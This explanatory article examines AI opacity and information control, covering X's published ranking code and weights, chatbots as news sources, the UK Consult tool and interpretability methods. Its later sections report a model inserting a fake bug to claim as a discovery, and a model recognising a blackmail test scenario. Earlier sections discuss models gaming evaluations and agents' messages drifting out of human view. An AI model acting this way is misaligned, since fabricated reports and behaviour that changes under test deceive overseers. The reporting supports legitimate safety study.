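# When AI systems control information that people cannot understand: the risks to ethics and public order

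## What does it mean for AI to control information that people cannot understand?

Banks, hospitals and armies use artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions or to help people make them, and the people affected often cannot find out how a decision was made. In an everyday case, a bank's software scores a credit card application and a letter tells the applicant that the system has declined it. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) uses this example to show that the applicant wants a justification, meaning reasons that a person can judge as fair or unfair, and not only a causal account of how the software reached its decision. Such reasons would expose a system that, for example, marks down foreigners.

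When a bank uses software to decide on applications, an applicant can be left without the reasons for a decision in several ways. The bank may know the reasons and decline to share them. Its own engineers may be unable to work out what the software responded to, even with full access to its files. Or they could work it out for one applicant in a day or two, but don't have time to do so for thousands. The applicant gets the same letter in each case. The popular phrase "black box" covers all three cases, but each needs a different remedy.

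### The basic terms

Information control is the power to decide what information people and institutions collect, show, rank, summarise, withhold or act on. A bank that scores applicants has a little of this power, and the company that runs the social network X has a great deal, because its software orders the posts in each user's feed. Usually a firm or a ministry holds the power and exercises it through software. The software itself holds it, in effect, only where people accept its output without checking it, which can happen whether or not the software wants anything.

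Public order means that people are safe, generally obey the law and settle disputes without violence. It depends on information control because police, courts, voters, buyers and sellers act on information that a person or machine has selected.

A model is a program that turns an input, such as a loan application or a question, into an output, such as a score or an answer. The output depends on the model's parameters, which are numbers inside it, many billions of them in the largest systems. A computer sets these numbers through training, rather than programmers choosing each one. It runs the model on many examples and gradually adjusts the parameters until the outputs get closer to what the developers want. Most current systems are neural networks, which pass the input through layers of simple calculations. Some networks are trained with feedback on whether each output was correct. Others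 are trained with only a broad target, such as winning a game of Go, or with no feedback at all, so that they have to find patterns in the data. In each case, according to Müller, the programmer ends up with patterns that look useful but does not really know how they came about.

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions over many steps, with little human direction. By contrast, a model that only makes recommendations leaves a person to decide whether to act on them.

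### Secrecy, incomprehensibility and volume

A system is opaque when the people concerned do not know how it works, whatever the reason. The simplest reason is secrecy. The bank that could explain its refusal but does not is keeping a secret, and so is the company behind COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool that some American judges consult at sentencing, when it treats the tool's formula as a trade secret. The remedy is disclosure, through a law that obliges the bank to give reasons or an auditor with a right to see the files. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) groups institutional secrecy with poor documentation and bad interface design as kinds of opacity that institutions can and should reduce. That seems right for most cases. But according to *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018), secrecy can be hard to remove, and removing it is sometimes undesirable. A bank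 that published its exact fraud rules would help fraudsters evade them.

An AI system's reasoning is incomprehensible if people could not follow it even with full access to it. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) imagine security software that has learned to pick out threats and flags somebody who carries no weapon. Giving the guards all of the software's parameters would not help them understand why it flagged that person or predict whom it will misjudge next. One remedy is interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Another is to use a smaller model whose steps a person can follow. Where neither is available, people can still look for evidence that the system is reliable, because trusting a method does not always require understanding how it works (*Black Boxes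 in Black Hole Imaging*, 2026).

Wood and Rebera's example also shows why it matters whether a system acts by itself. A guard who reviews the footage sees that the person has no weapon, and nothing further happens. If the same recognition software is in a weapon that selects and attacks targets on its own, perhaps where its operators can't connect to it, there may be nobody to catch the mistake.

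Review capacity is the amount of material that the available people can read and check in a given time, and output can exceed it even when every piece is clear. A well-known example is the proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any flat map on which neighbouring regions must differ. Beisbart (2021) recounts in *Opacity thought through* that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken relied on a computer to show that each of more than 1,000 configurations is reducible, which no human could show by hand in a reasonable time. Nobody had hidden anything, and mathematicians understood the rules the computer was following, but they lacked the time to do the work themselves. The remedy is more reviewers, less output, checks on a sample, or a second program that people trust to do the checking. Speed can also be a problem, as Wood and Rebera point out, because developers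 may retrain a system within weeks or months, so that a new version replaces the old one before anyone has finished reviewing it.

A large commercial chatbot is likely to have all three problems. Its owner keeps the parameters secret, nobody could understand them even if they were published, and the chatbot writes far more than the owner's staff could read. A disclosure law could therefore work as intended without helping the public understand the chatbot.

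### Burrell, Humphreys and Müller on opacity

The best-known alternative way to classify opacity is the scheme that the sociologist Jenna Burrell published in 2016. *Data over dialogue* (2025) lists her three forms as intentional concealment, technical illiteracy and cognitive mismatch. Intentional concealment is secrecy by a company or a state. Technical illiteracy means that people cannot read code or do not know how such systems work. Cognitive mismatch, the form closest to incomprehensibility, arises because a learning system adjusts a vast number of quantities at once to fit its data, and the result need not match the concepts and step-by-step reasons that people use.

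The three reasons above do not include technical illiteracy as a separate reason, because an applicant who cannot read code can ask someone who can. If the expert cannot understand the system either, the cause is something else. Burrell's scheme also has no separate category for output that its readers cannot keep up with. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which extends her scheme to AI governance, comes closer by attributing part of the problem to the gap between specialist knowledge and what institutions can review. It also adopts her practical point that one has to know which form of opacity one faces before choosing an intervention.

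Researchers disagree about how far cognitive mismatch can be cured. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* treats it and illiteracy as problems that developers can address by building explanations into the system. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* treats it as a limit to manage, for instance by giving patients a plain-language account and preserving their right to consult a human expert. The answer largely depends on whether an explanation reports what the model computed or is only an account that people find satisfying, which is hard to tell from outside the system.

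The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys came to the subject through computer simulations, such as those of the climate. In 2009 he defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is *essentially* epistemically opaque if the person could not know them all, given the kind of being they are. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) recasts the definition in terms of whether the person has access to every step of the justification and can survey it. Both definitions make opacity relative to a person. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) likewise stresses that a system is opaque only to a particular agent, and adds that better analytical tools may reduce what is impossible to know, though some systems may remain opaque even with the best tools.

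Beisbart thinks that Humphreys never settled what counts as a relevant element, and that choosing either large or small elements causes difficulty. If the elements are large, such as the state of the simulated climate on a given date, there are few enough for a scientist to know. If they are single additions and multiplications, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Beisbart grants that Durán and Formanek's version avoids this difficulty, since nobody can check the whole computation by hand however it is divided, but he objects that their version captures only the problem of checking.

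He imagines a scientist, Susan, who knows every calculation in a simulation and has checked them all. She knows that a variable stood above 1 at a certain step, and that just before, it stood above 0.8 and two other variables each stood above 0.1. She may still not see these earlier values as the reason for the later one, and she may have no idea what would have happened if one of the calculations had gone wrong. Susan can review an unlimited amount and still does not understand the simulation, which is probably the clearest argument for treating volume and incomprehensibility as separate problems. Humphreys's 2009 definition does not separate them.

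The separation holds in the other direction too. Beisbart's example is a British Met Office model that projected a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. A scientist can know in outline why the model produced that figure, from its starting conditions, its assumptions and tests that it solves its equations properly, without checking the sums. But the scientist cannot easily infer how the figure would change under different assumptions about clouds. Humphreys later moved towards incomprehensibility itself. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses the "representational opacity" that he attributed to neural networks in 2021. It also discusses his earlier paper with Ramón Alvarado, in which they ask whether some representations that match no familiar concept may be permanently unknowable.

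Müller distinguishes kinds of opacity by who lacks knowledge. In shallow opacity, a bank's customer does not know what the system does, but the bank could find out, so this is secrecy. In standard or "black box" opacity, the experts do not know either, which is roughly incomprehensibility. Müller adds deep opacity, which concerns what an analysis might one day reveal. Suppose a hospital wants to release patient records without names and asks an expert whether anyone could identify the patients. The expert can say what known methods would extract from the records, but nobody can say what a future method would extract or what combining the records with another dataset would reveal. Müller therefore argues that the patients cannot give informed consent and the hospital cannot honestly guarantee anonymity.

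Deep opacity fits none of the three reasons well. It would remain even if people had full access, a perfect understanding of the present system and unlimited time, because the missing facts lie in the future. It also has a different remedy, which is to avoid holding the identifying data at all. Müller describes a method in which a coin toss decides whether each respondent answers a question truthfully or at random. If the random answers split evenly between yes and no, the overall share of yes answers is half the true share plus a quarter. So if 40 per cent of the answers are yes, the true share is about 30 per cent, but no single recorded answer reveals that respondent's true answer.

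### From Wiener to Horvitz and West

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, raised this worry in a 1960 *Science* article on the moral and technical consequences of automation. He argued that people might in principle be able to criticise what a machine does, but not in time to intervene, because the machine would finish before they had the information they needed. So, he wrote, they had better make sure beforehand that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

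Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, devoted a chapter of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) to "incomprehensible programs", by which he meant large systems that teams of programmers had built over many years. By the time an institution relied on such a system, most of its makers had moved on. The parts were readable because people had written every line, but no one person or small group understood the whole. Weizenbaum feared that institutions would go on making decisions by rules that nobody could state any longer, and that nobody would feel answerable for the results.

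*Science* returned to the subject in June 2026 with an editorial, *A Narrowing Window to Understand AI*, by Eric Horvitz, the chief scientific officer of Microsoft, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL. It argues an opinion and presents no new data. Microsoft builds and sells the systems in question, so Horvitz has a close view of them and a stake in how people see them.

TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* reports two concerns about opacity. The first, operational opacity, can arise when people use AI to design and refine other AI. These cycles can run faster than human understanding, and in mathematical spaces that "resist intuition", so performance may keep improving while people know less and less about what produces it. This combines Wiener's problem of speed with incomprehensibility. The second, interactional opacity,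 concerns AI agents that exchange messages. The messages could drift away from human language and habits of reasoning while still working for the agents, until an outside observer can no longer tell how a decision emerged.

Horvitz and West also describe a growing asymmetry, in which AI systems represent people in more detail while people understand the systems less. Agents that stay with a person over long periods can build a model of that person's preferences and of "latent drivers such as fear, uncertainty, and the need for social belonging". Pettersen (2026), in *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*, an essay on the editorial, calls this a form of power even if the system has no will of its own. Horvitz and West also worry that people may lose interest in understanding AI, and that models may learn to recognise a test and give the answers that evaluators expect. Such a model would be concealing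 something without having been instructed to, and a law requiring its owner to disclose information would not cover that concealment. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* has a separate category, adversarial opacity, for strategic behaviour by a system under supervision.

Of these claims, only the one about AI refining AI describes the present. The drift in agents' language and the loss of interest are developments that could happen and that the editorial suggests watching for. It makes three modest proposals. Systems that help build their successors should also produce explanations people can examine, researchers should encourage agents to communicate in forms people can read, and tests should look more like real use. Horvitz and West think partial understanding is worth having if it catches risks early, and they do not ask anyone to understand every parameter.

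The literature is less alarmed than the editorial about how much understanding is enough. Pettersen thinks complete technical transparency is probably out of reach and would settle for a system that people can question at the level relevant to its use. They could ask what information it relies on, what its makers designed it to optimise, how uncertain the answer is, and who is responsible for harm. Müller responds to the complaint, which John Zerilli and colleagues made in 2019, that critics hold machines to a standard of explanation that humans do not meet. He replies that people have never demanded full transparency of one another either, only as much justification as the stakes require. Nobody minds an unexplained restaurant recommendation, but a patient who learns that a donor organ has gone to someone else is entitled to ask why.

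## How much of what people see do AI systems already decide?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a user sees, such as the posts in a feed. YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Facebook keep most details of how their systems work private. X is the only major social network to have published parts of its system as open source, code that anyone may read and reuse, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). That makes X the best case to study, though not necessarily a typical one. In January 2026, it had about 125 million daily mobile users, compared with 141.5 million for its rival Threads, according to Similarweb figures in Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026).

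People who open X land on the "For You" feed, which mixes posts from accounts they follow with posts from strangers. They can switch to a "Following" feed, which leaves out the strangers. According to Social Media Today, Elon Musk, who owns X, claims that the recommendations have been "purely AI" since November 2025. The published code supports his claim for the central step, predicting what each user will react to, but people still set many of the rules around it.

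### From 100 million posts to 35

X published the code on 20 January 2026 and expanded it on 15 May and 13 August. When a user opens the feed, X's servers first fetch a record of what the user has recently liked, replied to and shared, and a list of the accounts the user follows. A component called Thunder then collects recent posts from those accounts.

Another component, Phoenix, searches posts by everyone else. It represents the user and each post as equally long lists of numbers. It then multiplies the user's list by each post's list, number by number, and adds up the results. A high total means that the post resembles what this user tends to react to, and Phoenix keeps the posts with the highest totals.

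Panda (2026), in *Decoding X's algorithm*, reports that the system scans more than 100 million posts and narrows them to about 1,500. X's own notes contain neither number. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the August code, puts the smaller number at a few thousand. On either count, the software discards more than 99.99 per cent of the posts before it ranks any, so a discarded post has no chance of being shown, however well it would have scored.

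Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted, and posts containing words the user has muted. For each remaining post, the ranking part of Phoenix estimates how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, report it, block its author and so on. X's January notes list 15 such actions, while codepointer's *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See* counts 18 in the code itself, plus a prediction of how long the user will look at the post. By August there were about sixty predictions. The ranking model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model that Musk's company xAI had released earlier.

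The system then adds the predictions into a score, adjusts the score and sorts the posts. In the August version, it selects 50 posts and shows 35. It selects extra posts because a final filter for spam, violence and other unwanted material runs after the ranking and may remove some.

In its notes on the code, X (2026) claims of this design: "We have eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system." A feature here is a property that engineers choose to measure and use in the ranking, such as how often two users reply to each other. The version that Twitter published in 2023, before it became X, had hundreds of them, according to helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*. Because engineers had chosen each feature, they could at least say what information the system used. The new model learns which parts of a user's history matter, and nobody has written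 down what those are.

### How the score works

X's formula is short:

score = sum, over all the actions, of (weight × predicted probability of the action)

The weight is a number that sets how much an action counts. Likes and replies have positive weights, and blocks and reports have negative ones. For example, two hypothetical posts might compete for a place in a user's feed. Post A is a holiday photo, which the user will probably enjoy and scroll past. Post B is a provocative claim about a local election, which is more likely to draw the user into an argument or make them block the author.

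| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a like | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Predicted chance of a reply | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Predicted chance of a block | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Score if the weights are 1, 10 and −20 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Score if the weights are 1, 1 and −20 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

With the first set of weights, A, the photo, gets 0.10 for the like, 0.10 for the reply and −0.02 for the block, for a total of 0.18. B, the provocative post, gets 0.04, 0.40 and −0.08, for a total of 0.36, so it ranks first. If X cuts the reply weight from 10 to 1, B falls to zero and A ranks first with 0.09, even though the user, the posts and the formula are the same. Somebody who has the code but not the weights therefore cannot tell which post the user will see first.

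In August X published its actual weights, including 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −31.2 for a block. On these three actions A would score 0.069 and B 0.095, so B would win again. But if the model had put the chance of a block on B at 0.008 instead of 0.004, B's score would have dropped to about −0.03 and A would have won. The model calculates that probability from the user's history, using parameters that depend on the data X trained it on. An outsider who wants to know why X promoted post B therefore needs the weights, the parameters, the training data and the user's history.

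### What X published in each release

| | January | May | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence of steps and formula | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weights | No | No | Yes |
| Trained parameters | No | A small demonstration model | Not those of the live model |
| Training data | No | No | Synthetic data only |
| Handling of advertisements | No | Placement in the feed | Placement, but not the auction |

The experts who looked at the January release were unimpressed. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, readers could see that a block counted against a post and a reply in its favour, but not how strongly. The German outlet also noted that European regulators were putting pressure on X at the time. PPC Land (2026), which covers the advertising trade, found no code for advertisements, although Musk had promised it ten days earlier. TechBriefly's *New X algorithm uses Grok-like model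 to predict user engagement* (2026) reports that John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget the code was a "redacted" version, much like the 2023 release.

In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, says that earlier versions of the code openly revealed a preference for Musk's own posts. In the new version, such a preference could sit inside the trained model, where no reader of the code would find it, and nobody would have to put it there on purpose. In Wiedemann's account, the model has learned that posts with many reactions are interesting, and right-wing populists get a disproportionate share of reactions through insults and outrage, so Musk no longer needs to instruct his programmers. Wiedemann gives no measurements of the 2026 feed, and his account can't be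 confirmed or refuted from the published code. But his general point holds for a bias in any direction, because publishing the code reveals much less once a company has replaced written rules with a trained model.

The May release let outsiders run the whole sequence on their own computers. Bessi, who writes about machine learning, described it as a move from an "open source dump" to a "runnable system". The included model was a miniature for demonstration, with only two layers, so running it shows how Phoenix works in principle but not what the live version would predict for a real user.

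The August release disclosed much more. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a report on a Russian security news site, lists the weights. Copying a link to a post counts 20, forty times as much as a like. Reporting a post counts −234 and muting an author −58.8. Blocking counts only −31.2, though most people would think it harsher than muting. X also added the code that filters posts, the code that trains Phoenix, and synthetic data to experiment with. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports that outside researchers had trained and run the scoring system before publication. This is good evidence that the code works, but it doesn't show what the live model has learned, because a copy trained on synthetic data will end up with different parameters. *What's missing*, an anonymous inventory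 of the release, lists the live parameters among the omissions.

People misread even the published weights. The weight for a report is 468 times as large as the weight for a like (234 versus 0.5), so some people claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added an explanation to the code the next day. The report weight multiplies the chance that a particular viewer will report the post, not the number of reports it has received. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so without a large weight they would hardly affect the score. The walkthrough by codepointer had made the same mistake in January, when it multiplied invented weights by 10,000 likes and 100 blocks to explain why controversial posts spread.

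A post's score also isn't a direct measure of how many people see it. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warned against concluding that two to four times as many people saw them. Scores affect what users see, and users' reactions affect later scores, so only the company could measure the effect on audience size, by running experiments on its users.

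Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X did not release the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules, because spammers could use them to evade detection. The bank hides its fraud rules for the same reason, and it's a fair one, but it means the public can see what happens to a post once it has a label and not why it got one.

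The amount of material is also becoming a problem. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the codebase has grown a lot, and Kumari puts the increase at 10 to 15 times. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* is based on a reading of the code done with the help of AI. X has become a good deal less secretive since January, but some readers now rely on one AI system to understand another.

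### The rules that people at X still write

Many decisions in the August code did not come from a model. X multiplies the score of a post from a stranger by 0.75. Under certain conditions, it raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other. It moves some posts by authors with fewer than 1,000 followers up to around fifteenth place in the feed so that newcomers get an audience. An author's second post keeps 62.5 per cent of its score, and the third keeps about 44 per cent.

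These adjustments can change which post ranks higher. With X's real weights, post B scored 0.095 and post A scored 0.069. If the user followed A's author but not B's, B's score would drop to 0.071, just above A's. If B was also its author's second post in the ranking, it would rank below A.

The filters control information more directly. X applies 26 additional checks to posts by accounts the user does not follow, and some are tuned to catch as much spam as possible even if they make more mistakes. So a post can disappear from strangers' feeds while the author's followers still see and respond to it, and the author may notice only that no new readers are coming. One filter removes certain posts from recommendations during Brazil's 2026 elections to comply with the country's electoral law. Antipov also found a label marked for emergency use only, which puts a post behind a warning and keeps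 it out of the home feed. The code does not show who may apply the label or in what kind of emergency.

X says it wants people to be able to find out for themselves "whether a platform is limiting their reach" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). It is testing a page where users can download the labels it applied to their account and posts over the past month. The page lets authors see that a label exists, which they could not do before. At first, X is offering it only to a random selection of accounts that are at least a year old.

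### Chatbots as a source of news

A feed selects which posts a person sees, but the posts usually come from somebody else. A chatbot that answers a question about the news both selects the sources and writes the text, so the reader may never see the sources.

Few people use chatbots for news so far. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its annual Digital News Report, draws on surveys in dozens of countries and reports that 10 per cent of people use a chatbot for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. One per cent call AI their main source of news. Weekly use is 17 per cent in the youngest age group and 5 per cent in the oldest. The heaviest users are people who already follow the news closely.

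Across 45 markets, 42 per cent of chatbot users ask follow-up questions, 35 per cent get the latest news and 34 per cent ask for summaries. A third ask the chatbot whether a news source is reliable. These users hand over part of the judgement they would otherwise use to check the chatbot.

Only 20 per cent of the public trust news from chatbots, compared with 37 per cent who trust most news most of the time. Among people who use chatbots for news, the share who trust it is 44 per cent. Using chatbots may have increased their trust, or people who already trusted chatbots may be more likely to use them. A survey taken at a single point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

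Publishers worry that readers of an AI answer will not visit the original article. In the 27 markets surveyed on this question, 9 per cent of people use chatbots for news, and a little under half of those users say they always or often click through. That amounts to 4 per cent of all respondents, compared with 19 per cent for search engines and 17 per cent for social media, but the chatbot figure is low partly because so few people use chatbots for news. These figures are self-reported, and people tend to overstate their diligence. Those who click through from chatbots are more likely than users of search or social media to say that they want to verify the news or learn about its source, and less likely to say that they want more detail.

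The survey counted only standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Google also puts AI-written summaries above many search results. It omits them for some searches on breaking news but shows them for questions about the background to a story, so the share of people who read AI-written text about current events is probably higher than 10 per cent.

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, tested the quality of such answers for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They rated about 3,000 answers in 14 languages and found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of them. The most common was bad sourcing, which affected 31 per cent of the answers and included missing references and references that did not support the claim.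 Twenty per cent of the answers contained major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information.

An earlier, smaller test by the BBC alone had found significant problems in 51 per cent of answers, but the two tests covered different languages and organisations, so the difference is weak evidence of improvement. The raters also worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for readers. The AI companies have since replaced the models tested, so the percentages are not a measure of today's chatbots. The pattern still matters because a false source is harder to notice than a clumsy sentence, and most readers never follow the link.

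### When officials read the public through AI

AI can also decide what those in power see of the public. Governments often invite comments on a planned law and then have to read thousands of replies. In 2025 the British government tested a tool called Consult on a Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, such as fillers, which had drawn more than 2,000 responses. A language model proposed the main themes in the answers to each question, officials revised the list, and the model then matched each answer to the themes.

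Officials tested the tool by comparing its results with their own reading of the responses. The government reported that the two were nearly identical and that the remaining differences hardly affected which themes ranked highest. Later that year, it used Consult on more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. The government said the sorting took about two hours and experts then spent 22 hours checking. That is about a second and a half of checking per response, so the experts can have read only a small part of them.

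Testing the ranking of themes is reasonable if officials mainly want to know what most people think. But a consultation is not a vote, and its most useful reply may come from a single nurse who points out that a clause would accidentally ban a routine treatment. If the model files her answer under "concerns about safety" with 300 others, nobody learns about the clause, and a test of the totals would not reveal the problem because the ranking is still correct. Officials could look for missed points like hers by reading a random sample of responses in full, along with every response that was hard for the model to classify.

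### What remains in human hands

In both cases, people keep a great deal of control but exercise it indirectly. X's engineers can alter what millions of users see by changing the reply weight in one line of code, but they can't read the posts or predict which ones will be shown more. British officials approve the list of themes and write the final policy, but they increasingly learn what the public said from how the model sorted the replies.

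Ordinary users have simpler ways to choose what they see, such as following and muting accounts, switching to the "Following" feed or going straight to a newspaper. Nearly everybody still names something other than AI as their main source of news, but many of them find their news through search engines and social networks, where AI systems have already ranked it. Researchers have run experiments on live feeds to test whether such ranking changes what people believe.

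## Why can people not follow how these systems reason?

X's engineers can read every parameter in their ranking model, but they can't tell from those numbers why the model predicts that one user will reply to a post and another will ignore it. Researchers have three main ways to explain such a model's output. They can score how much each part of the input mattered, search inside the model for concepts that people can understand, or read the text in which the model works through a problem before it answers.

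An explanation is faithful if it describes the factors that produced the output. The best check is to change the factors it describes and see whether the output changes as expected.

### Why the parameters contain no readable reasons

Training leaves no written rule for an auditor to find, as X's ranking model showed. In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, a philosophical essay on black-box algorithms, Demichelis (2024) describes how the numbers inside a network lose their meaning. The computer starts with something people understand, such as the code for the colour red, and turns it into numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies and adds these numbers in many combinations, further weakening the link between any one number and the original colour. If neuron 456 holds the value 0.42, for example, nobody can say what that value refers to.

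Networks also represent more concepts than they have neurons, or units. They manage this by giving each concept a pattern across many units and letting the patterns overlap, which researchers call superposition. Suppose that a tiny loan model had only two units and that each fact about an applicant added these amounts to them:

| Fact about the applicant | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment | 2 | 1 |
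| Recently moved house | 1 | 2 |
| Long in the same job | 1 | −1 |

For an applicant who has missed a payment, the units are 2 and 1. For an applicant who has recently moved and has long held the same job, they are 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 − 1 = 1. The model has to treat these two applicants alike because it holds the same numbers for both, even though they share none of these facts. An engineer who sees a 2 in the first unit learns very little, because all three facts affect it. She also can't switch the unit off to stop the model from penalising people who move house, because that would change how it treats missed payments and steady jobs.

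Large models seldom confuse two applicants in this way, because each layer has thousands of units, enough for patterns that rarely interfere with each other, and only a few concepts are usually active at once. But the engineer is worse off than in the example, because she has the numbers without the table. Tran (2026) concludes in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, a paper on the international politics of AI, that even full access to a model's parameters may not reveal what caused a particular output.

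### Scores for which inputs mattered

Some of the most popular explanation methods do not look inside the model. One of them, LIME, hides parts of an input, such as words in a text or patches of an image, and runs the model again each time. It then fits a simple formula to the results. The formula gives each part a weight, which shows how much that part raised or lowered the output for this input.

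Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME in 2016, tested it on a deliberately flawed model. They trained the model to tell wolves from huskies using photos in which only the wolves stood in snow. Of 27 graduate students who saw examples of the model's results, including its mistakes, 10 trusted it. After they had also seen LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only 3 did. The explanations correctly showed that the model relied on snow, and anyone could confirm this by giving the model a picture of a husky in snow.

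SHAP, the other method that Demichelis describes, uses a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Each feature's score is the average of what it adds across every possible order of adding the features. Suppose a model puts an applicant's risk of default at 10 per cent if neither income nor debt is a problem, 20 per cent with only a low income, 30 per cent with only a high debt, and 60 per cent with both. Low income adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its score is 20. High debt adds 20 or 40, so its score is 30. The two scores add up to 50 points, the whole rise from 10 to 60 per cent.

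The arithmetic is correct, but it can mislead the applicant. If the bank tells her that her debt contributed 30 points, she may expect paying it off to lower her risk by 30 points. Her risk would fall by 40 points, from 60 to 20, because low income and high debt together add more risk than the two would separately, and an average of this kind doesn't show that. With hundreds of features, she would be unable to work this out.

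Ribeiro and colleagues admitted that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model, and nobody could take in such a description. Tran cites research in which different explanation methods gave contradictory scores for the same output, and warns that a company could use such explanations to meet a legal duty while concealing a bias. These explanations work well for catching a crude mistake that somebody can then confirm with a new test, but much less well as the official reason for refusing a person credit.

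### Reading concepts inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the values inside a network mean. Since about 2023, a common tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the jumbled values of the first network's units as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each pattern most strongly and give it a label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". Training the dictionary takes a lot of computing power, and the accuracy of the labels depends on the people or models that write them.

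*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a method that takes less computation, and applied it to Anthropic's Claude models. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position in the text, it keeps a long list of numbers that every layer updates. After the last layer, a fixed table of weights turns the list into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and these scores determine what the model writes next.

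The researchers wanted to read the list earlier, while the model was still computing. They measured how a tiny change in the list at a given layer would change the list at the final layer, both at the same position and at later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts, so that quirks of a single text would cancel out, and got one table of effects, J, for each layer. The reading is then

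token scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

where h is the list at the layer in question, W is the model's own final table of weights, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns them into shares that add up to one. The highest scores go to the words that such a list would, on average, make the model more likely to write at some point.

Claude completes the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears nowhere in the text, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42 some layers later, and finally 49.

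To test whether these readings affected the answer or were only by-products, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant" and left the rest of the list alone. The model then answered "6". On 50 questions that needed an unstated middle step, the answer changed to match the swap in 70 per cent of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent with the smaller Haiku 4.5. This is a much stronger test of faithfulness than asking people whether an explanation sounds right, but the method still failed in a substantial minority of cases, even on short factual questions.

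Much of what the model does never passes through these patterns. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model processed a Spanish text, it identified the text as French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But when they told it to continue the text, it wrote fluent Spanish. In another experiment, the model broke lines at about the right width, which requires some count of the characters, but the lens showed no number unless the researchers asked a question that needed the count. The patterns account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's internal numbers.

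The lens can still reveal things that a reader of the output would miss. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a piece of software and inserted a fake one that it could report as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" as it began to write the change, before any such word appeared in its output.

In another test, which concerned blackmail, the model played an office assistant that learned from emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model processed the scenario. When the researchers suppressed these patterns, the share of runs in which the model stated that it was in a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It still refused in the great majority, usually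 on ethical grounds. Somebody who had seen only the original 180 runs would have trusted the model too much.

Anthropic was studying its own products, and it invited outside experts to respond. Their responses appear in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One contributor, Neel Nanda, leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, a competitor. He is convinced that models have a kind of working memory and that the lens gives partial access to it. He is less sure about the blackmail result, because suppressing those words may only have stopped the model from writing that it was in a test, and what it writes affects what it does next.

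Nanda and two junior researchers also repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model whose parameters are public. The experiments on translation worked, those on holding a concept in mind had moderate success, and those on poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks the failures could be due to a mistake by his team or to the weaker model. On questions with a hidden middle step, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the middle step, so Qwen may have been taking a shortcut from "France" to "Paris". The central finding therefore has some independent support, but some details may not hold for other companies' models.

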